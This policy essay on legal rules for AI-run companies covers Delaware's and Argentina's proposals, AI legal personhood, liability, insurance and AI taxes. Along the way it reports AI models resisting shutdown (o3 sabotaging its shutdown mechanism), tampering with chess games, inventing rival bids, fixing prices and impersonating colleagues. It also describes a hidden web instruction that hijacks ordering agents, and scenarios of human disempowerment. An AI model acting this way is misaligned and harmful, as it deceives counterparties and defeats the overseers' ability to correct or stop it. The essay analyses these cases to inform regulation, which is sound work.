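| Owner | Stays: one member, which must be a Delaware company during the trial | Stays in an ordinary company, though Stanciuc reports that human shareholders are optional |
| Decision-maker | Removed from daily management | Optional in automated companies, compulsory in DAOs |
| Worker | Optional | Removed from ordinary operations by definition |
| Counterparty | Businesses only, if read literally | No limit in Article 14 |
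| Overseer | State committee and administrator | Registries, which may not add conditions of their own |

Delaware's draft removes the human manager but allows any number of human workers. Argentina's bill removes the workers and, in its original form, allows the directors to be removed too. Andon Market, Luna's gift shop, would fit neither proposal. It needs human staff, so it could not be an automated company in Argentina, and it sells to the public, so on a literal reading it could not join Delaware's trial. Both proposals suit a business that exists entirely on computers, and Delaware's suits one that sells only to other businesses.

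The ownership rules are weaker than the table suggests. Delaware's draft forbids an AIC to own another AIC but not to own an ordinary LLC that owns one, although the committee could refuse such an application. Argentina's bill lets single-owner companies own other single-owner companies. Such chains should still end with a person, as Scott Alexander argued, but the longer the chain, the harder it is for a victim to find that person, and the less likely the person is to know what the company at the bottom does.

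Delaware's proposal would give AICs overseers that ordinary LLCs do not have. Officials could inspect an AIC's records and suspend it immediately, and every applicant would have to swear that it can switch off its agent. But no rule would require anyone to monitor the agent while it works, so officials may learn of a problem only when the member or a victim reports it.

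## Would legal personhood make agents more accountable?

The Delaware draft and the Argentine bill both give legal standing to a company and treat the agent inside it as a manager or a tool. Some people would let the agent itself own property, owe debts and appear in court. Others fear that a company with no people in it would in effect give the agent that status. Supporters say personhood would give victims a defendant they now lack. Opponents reply that the agent would have little money to pay damages, and that richer defendants would use it to avoid liability.

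### What the status consists of

Legal personhood is a set of powers and duties. HITRECORD's *Should AI Have Legal Personhood?* reproduces a statement in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari counts opening bank accounts and making donations among the powers, along with property, contracts and lawsuits.

Legislators can grant some of the rights and duties of legal personhood without the rest. A company can own land but cannot vote or marry. A child can own a house but can back out of most contracts. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two human guardians to speak for it. A New York judge described personhood as all or nothing in a 2015 case about two chimpanzees, which is truer of the legal status than of the rights attached to it. A legislature could let an agent hold a deposit and be sued for it without granting it anything else.

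Legal personhood does not imply consciousness. *Beyond Personhood* traces the idea from Roman law to corporations, trusts and environmental entities, and argues that it has served practical purposes of government and has not reflected moral agency. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, separates instrumental reasons for extending personhood from inherent ones. Some campaigners want personhood for the AI's own sake, but the argument about accountability is instrumental, so it does not depend on whether software can feel anything.

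### Milei against Harari

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced the "non-human corporation", a company that could have human shareholders but would not need them, in the Financial Times in June 2026. He argued that such companies could not exist without limited liability, calling it a "precondition" and not "a luxury" (quoted in The Irish Times, *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought*, 2026).

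Harari answered in the same newspaper within days, focusing mainly on prison. Ámbito's *Yuval Harari volvió a criticar la propuesta de Javier Milei* reports a later interview in which he said that a human chief executive wants to save the company but also cares about their children and their freedom. An AI chief executive "would be a purely corporate entity", with no private life for the law to threaten. It would presumably do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be its equivalent of death.

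Milei's official reply to Harari, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), argues that the riskier AI-run firms are, the stronger the case for registering them, because a legal person has assets a victim can claim against. The state can also hold a registered company liable, seize its property or dissolve it. Milei thought Harari had contradicted himself, asking, "So, do AIs worry or not about punishment?" He argued that if bankruptcy is death for an AI, it has more at stake than an executive who risks prison, and should keep strictly to the law.

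The two claims are in tension, but both can be true of one company at different times. A company with $500,000 and steady profits has a lot to lose by cheating a supplier out of $40,000. A year later, the same company might have $60,000 left and have to repay $100,000 on Friday. It will certainly fail if it trades honestly, so even a one-in-ten chance of getting away with cheating the supplier is better, and a fine cannot make its position worse. A human manager could still go to prison, and that threat matters most when the company has too little left for fines to deter it. Milei promises the same penalties as for firms whose human managers do wrong, but one of those penalties is jailing the managers, which is impossible in a company run only by AI agents.

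Regulators could partly make up for this by stepping in early, while the company still has something to lose. Delaware's draft would support this by requiring minimum capital and allowing a company's immediate suspension.

Milei also thinks AI firms will probably avoid risk more than people do. The evidence so far is discouraging. In the Vending-Bench simulation, agents told to maximise their bank balance fixed prices and invented rival bids. Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood* reports that Harari cites an experiment by the non-profit Palisade Research in which AI models that were losing at chess tampered with the game. But neither experiment tested whether a penalty would have changed the agents' behaviour, because nobody fined them or closed them down.

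### One defendant for another

Whether legal personhood for agents helps a victim depends on who would be liable without it. When the hotel's purchasing agent invented a rival bid, the laundry lost $9,600 and could probably recover it from the hotel. If the law instead treated the agent as the laundry's contracting partner, and the agent had $2,000 in its own account, the laundry could recover $7,600 less. Someone robbed by an agent with a digital wallet and no known operator has nobody to sue today. With personhood, they could recover up to $2,000 from a wallet holding that amount.

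As with Delaware's trial, businesses like the hotel would volunteer, but the unknown operators would not. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), an American advocacy group, warned that personhood could insulate AI companies from liability. An engineer quoted in PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* called Argentina's plan "programmed impunity". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, wants agents to have "no more rights or freedoms than a laptop computer", according to Daily Maverick. A legislature could make the agent liable in addition to the hotel, rather than in its place, as employees are liable for their own wrongs alongside their employers. The Argentine and Delaware texts do not do this and mostly confine debts to the company.

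Harari also raised a political fear in the same interview. He asked what would happen if a country's richest company were run by AI and gave money to politicians in return for more rights for AI. He called the result an "AI state" and compared it with the Dutch East India Company, which burned Jayakarta in 1619 and ruled the region from the city it built there. Milei answered that the Dutch state had given that company its army and its power to make treaties, which no ordinary company has. Milei is right about the history, but a company rich enough to finance campaigns could also ask for new powers.

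Voters cannot remove the owners of ordinary companies either, and The Irish Times objects that firms have long pursued profit whatever the damage to people. But human owners can change their minds, fear for their reputations, and eventually die and leave their shares to others. A company without shareholders would have no human owners to do any of this.

A legislature could make agents legal persons without letting them make political donations, but judges could later add to the rights it had granted. American companies still cannot give money directly to candidates for federal office, but in 2010 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects their right to spend without limit on their own political advertising.

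### Electronic persons and state bans

In February 2017, before anyone had capable agents, the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123 for a resolution on robots. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

Most reactions to the idea of making robots legal persons were hostile. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, objected that people would take less care if the robot had to pay. More than 150 specialists signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. In 2019, a group of liability experts advising the Commission pointed out that an electronic person would need its own money to compensate victims. The group said this would in effect cap liability, and victims would try to get round the cap by suing the people or companies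 behind the robot. In October 2020, the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Mentat, an anonymous website, mentions Idaho and Utah, whose laws date from 2022 and 2024. Utah's law also denies personhood to animals, plants and bodies of water, so legislators were apparently thinking about rights for nature as well as software. Harari has called for a worldwide ban. In Future of Citizenship's *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*, a specialist in legal identity responded by asking what the alternative was. Under a ban, the company that deployed the agent remains the obvious defendant, but that doesn't help the victim of an agent with no known operator.

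The bans stop officials from treating a program as a person, but an Idaho company is still a legal person even if a program makes its decisions. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 was meant to close this gap by barring AI from serving as a company officer, director or manager.

### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American company law may already allow software to control a company by itself. A person forms a limited liability company and becomes its only member. The operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, commits it to do whatever a particular program decides. The person then leaves, and nobody replaces them. The program then controls a company that is a legal person, although the program itself is not.

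The obstacle is a rule in the uniform act on which many states base their law. It dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change, because the act does not list it among the rules that members cannot change. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that courts would be unlikely to accept this reading of a statute written for people in business. Even if courts rejected Bayern's reading, two companies that each owned the other might still satisfy a rule that every company needs a member.

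Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the possibility of companies run by algorithms seriously and wanted them banned. According to Arbel and colleagues, LoPucki thought such companies would be useful mostly for crime and could move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues think governments could limit such moves by controlling access to American markets and to computing power.

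Banks are a more immediate problem because they normally ask which people own or control a company before opening an account. A company without members would probably have to rely on cryptocurrency. Delaware's draft avoids this problem for its own AI companies by requiring each to have exactly one member.

If Bayern is right, a victim could still sue the company and take what it owned. But there would be no owner whom the victim could question or ask for more money, or who could shut the company down because it had become an embarrassment.

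### Which person, and which agent?

Arbel and colleagues would therefore require a human owner. They distinguish two things a court may need to know about an agent. "Thin" identity links an agent's act to the person behind it. "Thick" identity identifies which agent acted, where an agent means a set of programs with one coherent set of goals, however many copies and models it contains.

The algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a proposed legal entity run by AI agents and owned by identifiable people, who are listed in a public register. The agent in charge holds a secret digital key and can issue limited permissions to others. It might allow one copy to inspect a network's settings and another to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with a copy checks its permission against the register, so a $101 purchase would fail.

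Everything signed with an A-corp's credentials counts as the A-corp's own act. If the hotel's purchasing had gone through an A-corp, nobody would have to establish which of 17 copies had invented the bid, and the A-corp could not argue that one of them had exceeded its authority. The signatures would also make it possible to trace the message to the owner.

Arbel and colleagues concede that voluntary registration would not be enough. Someone hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it. Some agents would present false credentials, and some customers prefer not to ask for any. So they would eventually require agents that act in public to register, and businesses to check that they have, with penalties such as joint liability for businesses that don't. This answers the objection that only respectable operators would sign up. But it would also mean policing a great many small payments,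 and a criminal who used an open model and a foreign seller of computing power might still escape. Arbel and colleagues would keep limited liability, mainly to give people a reason to use the legal form, but would abandon it if experience showed that owners needed to pay more.

Arbel and colleagues begin their case for thick identity with a Wal-Mart employee who murders someone. If only Wal-Mart could be punished, the law would do little to deter the person who could most easily have prevented the murder. But punishing the agent only works if the law has identified the right one. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, nothing deters Betty. If the twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to whatever Betty does, and a court would have to punish both.

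In an experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Several models resisted more when told they were the only copy. At least some models therefore behave as if it matters to them that a copy survives, so deleting one of several copies might be a weak threat to them.

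### Who owes the debt after an agent copies itself?

Copying also affects who is in debt, in ways that depend on the rules. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) simulated a market with 16 providers of route planning and 8 customers, who posted 64 tasks and paid for them in advance. They made one exact copy of each provider's planning ability and ran the same market under three sets of rules.

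The technical record was identical under all three ways of treating copies, including the paths the planners found and the moment each task finished. But when copies counted as new suppliers, the market ended with 40 participants. When they counted as licensed capacity, it ended with 24, plus 64 temporary executors without accounts. When each copy counted as a successor of the original, it again ended with 40, and the members of each family shared their duties.

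Every task in the simulation succeeded, so it does not test what happens when someone fails to perform. Its rules can be extended by hand to cover that case. Suppose an agent with its own account has $10,000 and owes a supplier $9,600. It copies itself and tries to give the copy $8,000.

| How the rules treat a copy | What the supplier can collect (illustrative) | Who answers if the copy botches a new job |
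|---|---|---|
| New independent supplier | $2,000, all that the original has left | The copy alone |
| Licensed capacity | $9,600, because the copy has no account to receive the money | Read literally, an executor that no longer exists |
| Successor | $9,600, from the original and the copy together | The whole family |

Under the first set of rules, the supplier would have to ask a court to reverse the transfer. Most American states allow this when a debtor who can't pay gives money away, even without proof that the debtor meant to cheat. But the supplier would have to find the copy before it copied itself again and passed the money on.

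Licensed capacity protects existing creditors well. For new jobs, it is dangerous unless the law also holds the owner responsible for the executor. Otherwise, the owner collects the fees while the duty to perform falls on an executor that has no money and exists for only a few minutes.

Sharing duties across a family of copies looks best for the supplier, provided that the commitments a successor inherits include money debts. But it puts everyone else who deals with the family at risk. A copy that has worked honestly for a clinic for two years could lose the clinic's deposit because of something a distantly related copy did last week. Gurney and Morstatter leave open when a copy should inherit liabilities.

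Arbel and colleagues avoid the question by assigning the debt to the A-corp, which owes the supplier $9,600 whether it runs one copy or a thousand. Each copy gets only the resources that the A-corp gives it. The owner could still register a second A-corp and start again with the same software, leaving the debts in the first. Registration fees and capital requirements would make this slower than copying a program, but owners already leave debts behind in ordinary subsidiaries in the same way.

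### What could deter software?

Arbel and colleagues argue that fines can deter an agent whether or not it feels fear, because any agent pursuing a goal needs money, permissions and above all computing power. A fine makes the goal harder to reach, so an agent that takes this into account will avoid the conduct that leads to fines. Their online simulation lets readers see how language models respond when the penalties change, but it is more a demonstration than a study.

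The fine has to be large enough, which limits what a small company can be made to care about. Suppose an agent can gain $9,600 with a lie. If it is caught, its company loses everything it has, $20,000. The lie stops paying only if

**probability of being caught × penalty > gain**

so somebody would have to catch it at least 48 per cent of the time. If the company had $200,000 at stake, 4.8 per cent would do. Minimum capital therefore deters as well as compensates.

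For a penalty to work, the agent also has to care about what happens afterward. An agent that runs a company for years needs next year's money, but one that only has to book a flight by Friday loses nothing if the company is fined the following Monday. Arbel and colleagues expect the agents in charge to monitor these short-term agents closely, and expect companies that choose them badly to run out of money and disappear. Competition would remove companies that waste money, but not one whose agents did harm that nobody detected, and that company might well outgrow its honest rivals. The owner can also withdraw the profits at any time, so an agent has something to lose only while the owner leaves money in the company.

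Two of the same authors made a more ambitious argument about far more capable systems. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AI that pursues goals people do not share and could do serious damage. They chose these payoffs to describe the conflict:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

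Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment changes nothing, because it already expects people to switch it off or reprogram it.

Giving an AI only a right not to be deleted helps in some versions of the game. If people who exploit the AI must treat it well enough to leave it with 1,500, while they keep 3,500, the AI does better by obeying than by attacking. But this result is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and they would then do better by leaving the AI alone, so no amount would work. People would also always have a reason to withdraw the right, because every improvement for the AI comes out of their own share.

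Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI agents the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs, because trade can leave both sides better off. No court could enforce a treaty in which humans and AIs promise not to destroy each other, since the destroyed side could not sue. Courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a new drug, and a long series of them gives each side a reason to preserve the other. Suppose peaceful trade brings each side an extra 200 a year, starting now. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, that is worth 2,200 today, more than the 2,000 that either side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Attacking would bring the larger gain if trade were worth less than about 182 a year.

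In this example, peace becomes possible but not certain, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking first and nothing by waiting. Peace also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they will for longer than many expect, because even a superior AI gains by leaving some work to people. Comparative advantage guarantees that the trade is worth something, but it may be worth less than 182 a year.

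Institutions can hold someone accountable for a purchasing agent without settling that question, because today's agents work for people who chose to deploy them. An agent that books a flight by Friday will no longer be running on Monday, but its owner can still lose money or a licence, or in serious cases go to prison.

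## Should people be kept in, and what rules could do it?

Few people want to make every decision themselves. Shahidi and colleagues note that nobody enjoys watching an agent compile price lists for gas grills, because people just want the grill. The benefits of rules that keep people in an institution therefore have to outweigh the lost convenience.

### What people gain by delegating

Most people buy a house perhaps once a decade, often from sellers whose real estate agents negotiate every week. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to narrow this gap in experience by drawing on millions of past transactions. AI agents could also pick better phone contracts than people who misjudge how much they will use their phones, a mistake that phone companies profit from. Some tasks would become worth doing for the first time. Contesting a wrong $10 charge takes half an hour, which is worth $15 to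 someone paid $30 an hour, so most people don't bother. An AI agent that did it for 20 cents would leave the person $9.80 better off.

Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would be better off overall. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between shops, and it mostly didn't. Sellers may respond to cleverer buyers by making prices more confusing.

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes a more ambitious case, about people who now have no representation. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It builds on Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately if bargaining cost nothing.

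Suppose a factory would gain $400,000 by raising its emissions, which would cost each of 10,000 residents $50, or $500,000 in total. The plan does more harm than good, but no resident will pay a lawyer $200 to protect $50. If AI agents bargained for the residents at $1 each, the residents could jointly refuse any offer below $500,000, and the factory would drop the plan.

That works if the residents start with a right to clean air. If the factory starts with a right to pollute, the residents have to buy it out for, say, $41 each. They would all still gain, but anyone who stays out of the deal gets the same clean air for free, and easier bargaining doesn't change that. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that such deals tend to fail as the group grows, if joining is voluntary and nobody knows how much the others would be willing to pay.

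Krier accepts that who starts with which rights is a political choice, and that a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because he needs the cash. The state would still enforce contracts and forbid harms that nobody should be able to buy, such as an engineered pandemic. For people who can't afford a good agent, Krier suggests vouchers, modeled on Sweden's school vouchers, or a "right to an agent". A voucher guarantees an agent, but not one as good as the other side's. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to negotiate increasingly often, so that small differences in quality add up to large ones.

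One reader commenting on Krier's essay objected that some of the effort agents would save is useful. If applying for a job takes an evening, an employer learns something from the fact that a person applied.

### When owning is not enough

People could also give up both work and decisions and live on what they own. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues, in reply to Kulveit and colleagues, that people will still hold capital that earns a significant income after wages disappear. It concedes that only a small fraction of people own much.

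Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would spread ownership of AI companies. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million would hand over half their shares to a public fund, which would pay out 5 per cent of its average value each year. Sanders estimates the fund at $7 trillion, which would yield $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 a year for each American, despite the "month" in Reason's headline. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the law would probably lower the companies' value and therefore the payments.

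*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people probably would not stay in charge this way by default, even if they owned everything at the start. Spending alone would slowly erode their share of wealth. Suppose people own 99 per cent of all wealth, companies without human owners hold the rest, all wealth earns 10 per cent a year, and people spend three percentage points of their return. The ownerless companies' share grows from 1 to 4 per cent in 50 years and to 14 per cent in 100.

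People could lose control much faster. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that company owners may hand even big-picture monitoring to machines. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a later stage, in which nobody can separate essential infrastructure from AI without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills to take over. By then, shareholders could still vote to dismiss the agents, but doing so would close the company.

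*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as disempowered when they permanently lose any realistic means of changing the arrangement, which excludes depending on AI or handing it a task for a while. A family whose hotel is run by an AI agent can test this by asking whether it could switch to a different agent next month, or run the hotel by hand for a week. To be able to do so, the family needs to keep a few people who know how to run the hotel and records that a successor could use, and to pay for both even in years when nothing goes wrong.

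Competition tends to remove that kind of spending. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that harms such as the loss of dignity at work hardly count as business risks.

Public ownership could give the public some control as well as income. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and appoint directors in proportion to them. Senator Angus King objects that this creates a "built-in conflict of interest", because the government would regulate companies whose profits it shares (Chalfant 2026, *Government stakes in AI*). Arbel and colleagues want AI-run companies to have human owners, but rely on redistribution to deal with lost income and on politics to deal with lost influence.

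Six kinds of rule could help keep people in, or limit the damage if they leave:

| Instrument | Exclusion it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, capital and insurance | By cost | Higher prices, especially from small firms |
| Batch auctions and delays | By speed | Waiting |
| Reserved roles, a right to reach a person | By design, and by cost if every rival must comply | Wages, and people who only sign |
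| Identifying agents | By design, a little; mainly helps accountability | Privacy |
| Limiting permeability | None directly; shields the human economy | Lost trade |
| Taxing AI use | By cost, but barely at the proposed rates | Dearer AI, disputes over what to count |

### Making firms bear the loss

In the earlier contract example, a $30 human check pays for itself once the firm bears $2,143 of a $5,000 loss. A liability rule that made the firm pay 43 per cent of the loss would therefore be enough to bring back the human check.

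Liability has no such effect on a firm with only $1,000 to lose. A law could require that firm to insure against the whole $5,000. If the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, the premium per contract is $100 without a check (2 per cent of $5,000) and $30 with one, because the checker catches 70 per cent of the errors.

| Case (illustrative) | Premium without a check | Premium with a check, plus $30 for the checker | Cheaper for the firm |
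|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wrong 2% of the time, checker catches 70% | $100 | $60 | Check |
| Better agent, wrong 0.5% of the time | $25 | $37.50 | No check |
| Tired checker, who catches 25% | $100 | $105 | No check |

Insurance gives a firm a reason to bring back the human check only if the insurer knows about the check and charges less for it. If the premium were $100 either way, the firm would save $30 by doing without the checker. Insurers would have to measure how many errors the checkers catch, much as fire insurers inspect sprinklers, and this would test human oversight better than most laws do.

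A capital requirement also gives a firm something to lose, but it is expensive. The cooling company with $250,000 would need another $1.75 million to cover the $2 million of spoiled food. If the owner forgoes a profit of 5 per cent a year by holding that money in reserve, the requirement costs $87,500 a year. If such an accident happens once in 100 years, insurance for the same amount costs $17,500 a year plus the insurer's expenses.

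Insurers have little experience of AI agents' mistakes, and copies of one model can all fail on the same day. Fire insurers can pay for one house because the rest of the town isn't burning at the same time. Insurers might therefore exclude the worst cases from cover or leave them to the state.

Insurance could also help the victims of agents whose operators nobody can find. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. Insurers fund it through a levy, which they pass on to motorists in their premiums. A similar fund for agents would compensate victims but would not punish the operators responsible.

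### Slowing the market down

Cramton and colleagues propose trading shares in batch auctions held every tenth of a second. This would end the races between trading programs, but it would still be too fast for people, who need about twice as long just to react. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by even less, 350 millionths of a second.

In a batch auction, the interval for collecting bids has to be long enough for the slowest person the market wants to keep. A hotel that needs a laundry could accept bids until five o'clock and open them together. A supplier that takes 31 minutes to make an offer, because a person checks each one, would then not lose out for being slower than a rival that answers in 36 seconds. The check would still cost $30, so the auction would not help the supplier compete on price.

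Chen and colleagues describe two cases in which slower trading already works. Feeding America, a network of American food banks, allocates donated food through daily rounds of sealed bids, so a food bank without staff to watch an auction can still compete. On Euronext Amsterdam, the continuous order book's share of customers' trading in large companies fell from 65 per cent to under 45 per cent between 2020 and 2025, as trading moved to the end-of-day auction. Part of that shift probably has nothing to do with speed, because index funds want the closing price.

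Delays are a problem when a trade is urgent. A warehouse that needs electricity at 3:14 can't wait for an auction at 5:00. Delays also give traders who gain from speed a reason to set up a faster competing market, unless a regulator covers both. In Chen and colleagues' simulation with simple trading programs, trading in batches improved prices when slow traders were present but made no difference when programs traded alone. That suggests using batches in markets where people still trade.

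### Reserving places for people

A law can also reserve a job for people. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949. Oregon had a similar law from 1951 until 2023, when it let drivers serve themselves at most stations. These bans lasted for decades because a petrol station can't move abroad and its local rivals face the same rule. Drivers paid the wages through the price of petrol. The attendants kept their jobs but gained no say in running the stations, so reserving a job can keep people as workers without keeping them as decision-makers.

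A rule that reserves a decision for people is hard to make effective, because an official who signs 2,000 refusals a day technically complies with it. The rule would also need to limit how many cases each official decides.

A right to reach a person protects people when they deal with a business or an agent, mainly against systems designed in ways that exclude them. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that lets customers of large companies ask for a person instead of a machine. New York City has similarly required most shops to accept cash since 2020, largely for the sake of people without bank accounts.

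The right to ask for a person costs little if few people use it. Suppose a hotel chain takes 10,000 bookings a month, 2 per cent of guests ask for a person, and each call takes ten minutes at $24 an hour. The calls cost $800 a month, or 8 cents a booking, compared with $40,000 a month if a person handled every booking. The chain might try to save the $800 by making people wait an hour, so a useful law would also limit the waiting time.

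### Knowing whose agent it is

To identify an agent, an issuer such as a bank or a government confirms who is behind it and gives it a digitally signed credential. A shop checks the signature against the issuer's public key and refuses the agent if the issuer has cancelled the credential. If the agent then cheats, the shop knows whom to sue. Mona, the café's agent, wrote to officials in her colleagues' names. A credential requirement would have stopped those e-mails or exposed their sender.

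Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, expects companies to build most of this infrastructure themselves, because customers want agents they can control and shops want to keep malicious ones out. The state's one clear duty is to let others check whether a government ID is genuine.

Chan thinks there are weaker incentives to build safeguards against failures that hit everyone at once. For example, a supplier's website could carry a hidden instruction that hijacks the stock-ordering agents of every company using the same model. Companies could pool anonymous data to spot such an attack and agree on a way to suspend their agents, but rivals are reluctant to share data. American financial authorities standardised trading halts only after the 1987 crash, and created a council to watch for system-wide risks only after the 2008 financial crisis. Chan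 recommends that governments mostly monitor for now.

Identification can help keep people in if it lets institutions treat people and agents differently, for example by reserving some appointments for human callers. Shahidi and colleagues describe the World Foundation's attempt to identify each person once by scanning their iris. Such a system can keep people's names private, but it needs mass adoption to work.

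Charging for contact is simpler. The network company Cloudflare lets websites charge agents for each page they read, and Shahidi and colleagues expect some social media sites to charge for posts. If plumbers charged 10 cents per request, a customer who asked five of them for quotes would pay 50 cents, while a company that sent 100,000 requests would pay $10,000.

Any link between agents and people also creates a record of what those people buy, read and ask for. Chan warns that companies or governments could use such systems for surveillance, that attackers could steal the records or impersonate someone, and that each platform might accept only its own credentials, which would lock users in.

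### Keeping the two economies partly apart

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate currency for agents, which could contain a crisis if its supervisors limited how fast anyone could exchange it for dollars. Suppose agents hold credits worth $10 million and the exchange converts at most $100,000 a day. A thief or faulty program that took every credit could turn only 1 per cent of them into dollars on the first day, which leaves people time to notice and cancel the rest. With today's dollar-backed stablecoins, a thief might move all $10 million in minutes.

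The cap would slow down honest users just as much. A firm that earned $300,000 in credits on Monday might wait until Thursday for its money, and would soon prefer customers who paid in dollars. A firm that traded only in the insulated market would mostly lose business, like a hotel that refuses bookings by agents.

A separate currency can work when one organisation runs the whole market, as Feeding America does. Its food banks bid for food with a currency called shares, which they cannot buy with dollars, and those that serve more poor people receive more shares. A food bank with rich donors therefore can't use their money to outbid one in a poor district. A government could similarly give every citizen equal credits for their agents to use when bargaining over street parking, for example. Nobody runs the whole market for hotel rooms, so regulators or the largest payment companies would have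 to impose an agent currency there.

Insulation of this kind reduces how much the agents' market can hurt people outside it, but it doesn't bring any of them back in.

### Taxing AI use

AI companies usually bill by the token, a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on that bill in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. With a 10 per cent tax, a company that charged $1 would owe the government 10 cents.

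The main purpose is revenue. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, reports that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of the whole economy:

**(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))**

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60 per cent of income, the limit is 46 per cent of the economy. If their share falls to 20 per cent, the limit falls to 18 per cent.

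Three House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the US Congress on 6 August. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that large AI companies would pay 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise with unemployment once it passed 5 per cent. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a policy tracker's summary, adds that the unemployment measure includes people who have given up looking for work, and that some research and non-profit uses are exempt.

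According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026), money from the tax would pay for new jobs in areas such as housing and child care. Every $100 billion of taxed revenue would raise $3 billion, enough for about 43,000 jobs at $70,000 each.

The sponsors also hope that the tax will discourage companies from replacing workers, but these rates are far too low for that. Suppose a task takes a person two hours at $60 an hour, and an agent does it for $3. A 2 per cent tax adds 6 cents to the agent's cost. The rate would have to be 3,900 per cent to make the two equally expensive.

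Irwin and colleagues' token tax would do even less to protect the person's job, because it would apply only to final consumers, so as not to discourage investment. A hotel that replaced its purchasing staff with an agent would pay no tax on the agent's tokens. Irwin and colleagues also argue that a token tax keeps its value as models become more efficient, because the number of tokens stays the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but a tax set as a percentage of the bill raises less when token prices fall, unless people buy enough extra tokens to make up for it.

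The tax is also difficult to collect. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the think tank American Action Forum, asked how anyone would identify a single token. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and a company can hide some of them or quietly use a cheaper model.

Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies check the counts from outside, charge a standard rate for each type of model if that failed, and inspect the model as a last resort. They admit that only the last would work today. A company that runs an open model on its own machines would escape all three. The House bill tries to cover this by taxing companies that use open models to cut their workforce costs. Tax inspectors would then have to decide why a company had bought its software.

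*Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) argues that taxes should limit harm as well as raise money. It proposes making autonomous AI programs legal persons and pushing their owners to put each one in its own company. A separate company is easier to tax, but unless it had to carry insurance, it could have too little money to compensate victims.

### Rules that stop at the border

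All these rules raise the cost of doing business where they apply, and companies can move to places without them. For example, a firm might pay $60 per contract for a human check and insurance, on top of $3 for its agent, while a competitor in a country without such rules pays only the $3.

Some governments gain from offering rules that cost companies less. Delaware would gain from a popular new company form because it relies heavily on company taxes and fees. Argentina's government is trying to attract AI firms by promising not to regulate AI. Since 2024 it has also offered large investors a company tax rate of 25 per cent, instead of up to 35, and a 30-year guarantee against harsher rules. An anonymous operator can run an agent from a rented computer abroad without relying on either place.

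American lawyers have argued for decades about whether this kind of competition is harmful. William Cary called Delaware's company law a race to the bottom in 1974. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in companies with bad rules, so states had reason to offer good ones. Winter's argument works for investors, who choose what they buy, but not for a wholesaler whose food an agent has spoiled, because a wholesaler who isn't buying anything from the company can't respond to bad rules by paying less.

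Shipping has dealt with a similar problem. Many shipowners register their vessels in Panama or Liberia, partly because it is cheaper. Since 1982, European port authorities have coordinated their inspections of foreign ships and can detain unsafe ones. A 1969 international convention requires large oil tankers, whatever flag they fly, to carry insurance against spills to enter member countries' ports. Oil importers finance a separate fund that pays when that insurance falls short. An owner can still register in a lax country, but gains much less from it.

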